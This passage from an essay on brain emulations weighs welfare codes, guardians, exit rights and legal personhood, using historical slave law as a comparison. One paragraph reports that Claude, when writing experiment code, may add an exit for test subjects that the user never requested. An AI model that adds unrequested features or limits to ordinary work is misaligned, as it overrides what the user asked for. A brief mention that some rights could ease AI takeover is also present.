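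Another worry is that hypothetical victims will distract attention from real ones. *Sex Robot Matters* (2016), an article on the rights of machines, opens with a United Nations estimate that almost 21 million people are victims of slavery. They have a much stronger claim to help than emulations that may never exist. But the comparison requires only that legislators have tried before to protect people while leaving them as property, and that records of the results survive, so nobody has to rank an emulation's suffering against that of people enslaved today.

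In *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds*, O'Keefe (2018) expects that research on how formerly enslaved people, animals and young children gained legal protection will be crucial for protecting digital minds. He thinks the extension of rights to corporations is probably a poor guide.

Of his three groups (animals, children and enslaved adults), enslaved adults are the most like owned emulations, because an animal cannot tell a court what it wants and a child's dependence ends with adulthood.

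## A welfare code for owned or leased emulations, tested against the history

No country has a law on how owners should treat emulations. Philosophers and a few lawyers have published proposals, some about emulations and some about AI in general.

### Proposals for emulations

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of a virtual animal by analogy with a real one, so if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. He took a similar view of human emulations in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, saying it is better to assume that they feel and deserve rights, even if we have doubts.

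His main practical suggestion, which Chomanski (2022) quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability*, is that emulated people should have strict privacy and should own the machines they run on, or at least have legal protection for them, since the hardware is in a sense their body. This would take away most of a host's power, because a company that did not control the machine could not easily pause or copy the person on it. At a 2013 conference he also raised "time-rate rights", such as a right to run in real time to keep up with people outside. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports the talk and adds a list of seven rights, including the rights of emulated people not to be shut down or edited against their will.

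Chomanski doubts that officials would enforce such protections. He borrows a definition under which B is vulnerable to A if B needs something to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. An emulation would depend on her host for computing time much as a small child depends on a parent, but she would have an adult's mind and might remain dependent for her whole life.

Chomanski doubts that governments could protect emulations well by licensing their makers, monitoring those makers and punishing abuse. He cites studies in which child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he finds little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect research subjects. He would rather let emulations choose who protects them. They could pay protection agencies out of their earnings, or choose their own citizenship, so that agencies or governments would compete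 for their money.

The Berbice records support his distrust of officials. But an owned emulation would have no earnings and could not move, so she could not hire an agency. His scheme would protect emulations who were already largely free.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, has an *Ethics Framework* open for public comment. The framework lists themes such as moral status and oversight but sets no rules for owners. ORF (2026), an Indian policy institute, discusses gaps in regulation but calls large-scale emulation a distant reality.

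### Proposals for AI in general

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) covers all conscious software, including emulations. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can consent. They add that consent is not enough, because a maker could engineer an AI to consent, or one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass".

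They also suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind veto later changes to it. An owner who wanted to make the translator love unpaid work would then have to ask a saved version of her from before the edit. In 2023 they called government regulation premature and expected none until AI assistants became almost human-like, which has now largely happened.

*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. This criticism may be fair for AI systems with alien minds, but it applies less to a human emulation, whose needs would start out close to a human's.

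*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, sign contracts and sue humans who injure them. It also suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, which would mean banning anyone from reloading a saved copy of a digital person who had objected to being reloaded. But it does not favour as many rights as possible, since some could make it easier for AI systems to take over. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, opposes legal personality for present AI, mainly because no system has been shown to experience anything, and sums up his position as "guardianship today, openness tomorrow".

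### An illustrative code

The articles below illustrate what a legislature might write if it adapted the old slave codes to owned and leased emulations. Nobody has proposed them as law.

| Old provision | Illustrative article |
|---|---|
| Weekly food ration | 1. Of every 24 hours that an emulation experiences, at least 14 are free of work, and her owner pays for the computing. |
| Clothing allowance | 2. She has a tolerable virtual body and surroundings. |
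| Limits on whipping | 3. Nobody may cause her pain, fear or isolation to punish her or make her work. |
| Care of the old and sick | 4. An owner who no longer uses her must preserve her and pay for her to go on living. |
| Ban on splitting families | 5. An owner may not separate her from another emulation if the two have registered a close tie. |

The owner, the lessee and the host would each be liable for a breach, so a lessee could not escape responsibility as John Mann did.

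**Computing time.** An emulation without computing time stops rather than going hungry, and she notices nothing until she restarts. The ration therefore has to guarantee her time for herself. An owner might try to avoid this by restoring her to a rested state at the end of each shift, as Emma's makers do in Bradley and Saad's story, so the article would have to count hours across restarts. The ration could also fail as the French food ration did, if an owner told an emulation to earn her own computing time in her 14 free hours, which would leave her to bear the risk of a week without customers.

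**A tolerable body.** Zanichelli and colleagues set out two views of how good a simulated body must be. On one view, a crude substitute might leave a person clumsy and unlike herself, because her reflexes and skills fit the size and muscles of her original body and hormones constantly affect how she feels. On the other, the brain can adapt as long as the body lets her act on her surroundings and sense the result. A code that required a "tolerable" body would let the owner choose between these standards until somebody complained. Berbice's clothing law failed because it was just as vague.

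**Induced pain.** Managers in Berbice replaced the whip with the stocks and the dark room, so article 3 covers anything an owner does to punish an emulation or force her to work. An official applying it must judge the owner's motives, which are easy to disguise. The owner could also switch from punishments to rewards, making ordinary life as bare as article 2 allowed and offering a window, music or a call to a sister to those who met their quotas. Employers of apprentices did much the same when they withdrew salt fish and other customary extras.

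**Preserving the obsolete.** An owner could meet a bare duty to preserve an emulation by storing her file and never running it again, so article 4 makes him pay for her to live. Bostrom and Shulman suggest spending about 0.1 per cent of an AI's budget on storing it. If every hour of experience costs the same to run, that share would give an emulation who had worked for 50 years about 18 more days of life. A decent retirement would cost far more, so some owners would abandon their emulations, as Roman owners abandoned sick slaves. A company could also go bankrupt. Louisiana's edict secured hospital bills against the plantation, and a modern law could make owners pay into an outside fund while the emulation was still earning.

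**Close ties.** Letting emulations register their own ties would protect siblings and friends, whom the Berbice rule left out. However, an owner could copy a woman's husband, leave one copy with her and sell the other, who would lose his wife even though she still had a husband. An owner could also separate a couple by running them at different speeds. If the husband ran at a speed factor of 1 and his wife at 1,000, she would live through almost three years during each of his days. The Code Noir let the buyer of part of a family claim the rest for nothing, but that penalty would mean little to a seller who kept a backup of everyone he forfeited.

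### What a quarterly return would miss

These articles would protect an emulation only if somebody learned of a breach soon enough to help her. If legislators copied the reporting intervals of the 1820s, her owner could breach the articles for a very long time before anyone found out.

| Calendar time | Earlier use | Experienced at speed factor 10 | Experienced at speed factor 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
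| One day | A short delay | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| Two days | Deadline for recording a punishment in Berbice | 20 days | 5.5 years |
| Three months | Returns under the Mauritius draft | 2.5 years | 250 years |
| Six months | Returns in Berbice | 5 years | 500 years |

At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation who complained just after an office closed at five would wait 1.8 subjective years for it to open at nine the next morning. If the law gave her calendar Sundays off, she could work for 16.4 years without a break and then have 2.7 years of rest. Bradley and Saad imagine a much faster case, in which makers put Emma through about 10 million subjective years of testing in just under two calendar years. If a single copy lived through all of it, a one-day delay would last about 14,000 years for her.

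Limits on how long an owner can hold an emulation should be set in both experienced and calendar time, and she should be released when she reaches either limit. Counting only experienced time could leave a slow emulation worse off. At a speed factor of 0.1, an indenture of three experienced years would last 30 calendar years, by which time her family might be dead.

Counting in experienced time would also overwhelm human inspectors. A thousand emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would generate four million quarterly returns a calendar year, or about 11,000 a day. The inspectors would have to be software running at a similar speed, and the public would have to trust that software.

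A complaint could instead trigger an automatic change of speed. Suppose an investigation takes 90 days. If the emulation stays where she is, she might experience 246 years with the person she has accused. If she moves to an outside host, she waits 90 days when run in real time, or experiences no wait if the host pauses her. But pausing her could separate her from people outside, and nobody could question her while she was paused. Her owner would also lose up to 246 years of her labour, which would give him a strong reason to stop the complaint from getting out.

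He would lose much less if he could start another copy in her place. That copy would then face the treatment she had complained about, so the pause would have to cover every copy under the same management.

### One complaint and a thousand copies

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the translator and one of them complains of isolation. According to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), some supporters of emulation think that each copy immediately becomes a distinct person and that ending it is a death. Bostrom and Shulman compare closely related copies to earlier and later stages of one life, and think such copies might share some rights and responsibilities.

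On either view, the complaint is good evidence about the other 999. They have nearly the same mind, so conditions that one finds unbearable will probably distress the rest. Their silence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the owner decides which copies survive. If one copy in ten objects to a job, he can run ten, delete the objector and make a thousand more from one of the others. An inspector who interviewed them all might hear no complaints. A sensible law would therefore bar an owner from deleting any copy until an outsider had spoken to her.

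A fair price is harder to set if one copy buys her freedom. Suppose a company owns 1,000 copies, each copy earns it $10,000 a year after costs, and a replacement costs $100. If only the buyer goes free, $100 might be a fair price, because the company can replace her for that amount. But if she can then make copies of herself, she could undercut the other 999 and ruin a business that makes $10 million a year. An appraiser could defend almost any price between $100 and many millions, and an owner might bribe the appraiser, as Valentina's owner in Havana did when much less money was at stake.

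If one payment freed all 1,000 copies, the price would have to cover the whole business. The copies could pool their savings, although each would gain by letting the others pay. The company could then start another 1,000 copies from the stored file, unless the sale included the file.

Coartación suggests a compromise. One copy's payment would free only her, but each other copy would keep the same fixed price and get credit for the instalments she remembered paying. A coartada's children did not share her fixed price. If copies did not share it either, an owner could wait until the translator had paid nine-tenths, copy her, delete the original and charge the copy the full amount. Even with a shared price, he might restart her from a file made before she began to save, so the law would also have to attach the fixed price to every stored file.

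According to Live Science, Sandberg raised other questions about copies, such as whether a person's contract binds both the original and the copy, and whether both remain married. Slave law offers little help in answering these questions.

### Who should keep the log

The punishment registers depended on managers' honesty, and a log that the host kept would have the same weakness. The host could make later changes detectable by sending an outsider a hash of the log, a short code computed from the log's contents that changes if anyone alters them. If the host sent one every hour, an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 would experience about 42 days between hashes. Hashes also would not reveal entries that were false when the host made them.

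A log that an outsider recorded directly from the machine would be harder to fake, and it would survive if the host deleted the emulation. But it could also contain enough information to rebuild her. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a starting model and a full record of its inputs may be enough to reproduce a mind's final state exactly. The outsider would hold something close to another copy of her, which a thief could run. The log would also reveal far more of her private thoughts than any plantation book. One option is to encrypt the log so that opening it requires both her key and a court's, and to give a guardian a copy of her key in case the host deletes her.

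Neither kind of log would cover a copy that the host never declared. Chomanski suggests that protection agencies might look for secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. If a host's declared emulations should use 100 megawatt-hours a month and its meter shows 150, a third of the electricity is unaccounted for. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as other software on the same machines, but inspectors could use it to decide where to look.

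To protect privacy, Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector with full access that reports whether anything criminal is happening and then discards its memories of the visit. Everybody could check the inspector's code. This would protect trade secrets, but a yes or no answer would lose the detail that made the British returns so damaging to slave owners. The inspector should at least publish how many hours each host's emulations spent working, isolated or in pain.

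Counting hours in pain assumes that somebody can measure pain. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) argues that brain emulation makes digital suffering measurable. An emulation's pain circuits would be easier to monitor than those of a living brain. But somebody who doubted that emulations feel anything would still doubt it after seeing that an emulation's pain circuits were active.

### Four ways to protect the same emulation

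If a host isolates the translator from midnight until 8:45 a.m., she spends a year alone at a speed factor of 1,000. The table compares what could happen next under four designs.

| Design | Who can act | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare floor only | An inspector, if one finds out | The owner pays a fine and keeps her |
| Floor with an independent guardian | The guardian, who can see her log | The guardian moves her and sues for her |
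| Floor with exit and earnings | The translator | She leaves, if another host will take her |
| Full legal personhood | The translator and a public prosecutor | She leaves and sues, and the host may face a criminal trial |

#### A welfare floor only

Minimum welfare standards suit a legislature that does not know whether emulations feel anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* advises against delaying regulation until there is a consensus on which systems are conscious. A modest law could lead to a stronger one, and even reports that nobody acted on at first might later persuade voters, as the Protectors' reports did in Britain.

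But a first step can also become an excuse to stop, as amelioration did for a time in Britain. To guard against this, the law could expire after ten years unless the legislature reviewed it. It could also rule out, from the start, any compensation for owners if emulations are ever freed. Britain compensated slave owners after an industry had grown up around their property. A legislature could settle the matter much more cheaply before anyone owned an emulation.

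#### An independent guardian

A guardian would help emulations who could not speak for themselves. Sandberg warns, according to Live Science, that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom we would have a duty to look after. A paused emulation could not complain either. The law already provides guardians for some things that cannot speak, such as New Zealand's Whanganui River, an example Chesterman gives. But the translator, unlike the river, could disagree with her guardian, so the guardian should have to follow her instructions whenever she could give them.

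To be more useful than the Protectors of Slaves, a guardian would need the power to move an emulation to another host, and far fewer wards than they had. Lawsuits might provide the money. Chomanski suggests letting anyone sue on behalf of an abused animal emulation and keep part of the damages, which is similar to the reward that Berbice promised informers. Chomanski concedes that people who profit from such lawsuits would benefit financially if the abuse continued.

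#### Exit and earnings

If the translator can leave, she does not have to prove that anything happened overnight, and her host knows this in advance.

Some AI systems already have a narrow kind of exit. Anthropic's Claude can end a small share of its conversations. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when Claude writes code for experiments on other AI systems, it may add a way for the subject to end the session, even if the user has not mentioned welfare. An emulation who could end a task but not leave her host would be in roughly the position of the five women whose manager put them in the stocks for refusing to carry megass.

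A real exit would also cost money. Suppose the translator earns $12 an hour, pays $10 an hour for computing and needs $10,000 to move to another host. She must work 5,000 hours to save enough, which is two and a half years at 2,000 hours a year. If competition from her own copies cuts her pay to $10.10, she must work 100,000 hours, or 50 years. At a speed factor of 1,000, what is 50 years for her would take only 18 calendar days, so a legislator might think she had gained her freedom quickly.

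The Romans let some slaves run businesses with a fund called a *peculium*, which still legally belonged to the master. Chesterman notes that some writers offer the *peculium* as a model for AI, but he considers discarded slave law a weak foundation. An emulation would need earnings that her owner could not take back. A right to leave would also do her little good if her old host could start another copy of her, so it would need the ban on reloading that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests.

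Even with all this, exit would work best for emulations whose skills were in demand. Damaged and obsolete emulations would be no better off than the field slaves who could never save enough for coartación.

#### Full legal personhood

Of the four designs, only full personhood would leave the translator without an owner. It would also bring her under general laws on assault, wages and imprisonment, which human voters would be reluctant to weaken because they rely on them too.

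The kind of personhood matters because a legal person can still be owned, as a company is by its shareholders. An emulation with the same status could sue in her own name, but her owner might decide whether she did. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes this "fictional" personhood from the kind that gives members of society fundamental rights. It finds a growing consensus that the usual reasons for considering AI personhood support the second kind.

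*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that lawmakers can adjust to solve particular problems. That flexibility might help with copies of emulations, which fit badly into existing law. But the French crown also adjusted the bundle to suit its needs, holding slaves responsible for their crimes while denying them standing. If lawmakers design a bundle that is useful to everyone except the emulation, it could look much like a slave code.

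Giving emulations full rights could reduce everyone else's political power and income. If one emulation with a vote copied herself, and the copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber ten million human voters on the 24th day. A basic income of $10,000 a year for ten million people costs $100 billion. If 90 million emulations joined them and the budget stayed the same, each person would get $1,000. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) worry about minds whose claims to resources are superhumanly strong, but minds with ordinary human claims would also cause trouble if they multiplied this fast.

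Chesterman adds that companies could use legal persons to avoid blame. A host might have the translator sign a risky contract in her own name, knowing she had no money to pay damages. Employers could also mass-produce voters who agreed with them.

Most of these problems come from unlimited copying. A legislature could make all copies of one person share a single vote, but that would make each copy a lesser citizen because of how she came into existence. Limiting copying itself would be fairer. The law might require anyone who makes a copy to get a licence and set aside enough money to support her. Every copy who existed would have full rights.

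People would still make some copies illegally, and those copies would have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest limiting their political power so that nobody gains by creating them. A gentler rule could delay their right to vote for a few years, give them every other right immediately, and make whoever copied them pay for their support.
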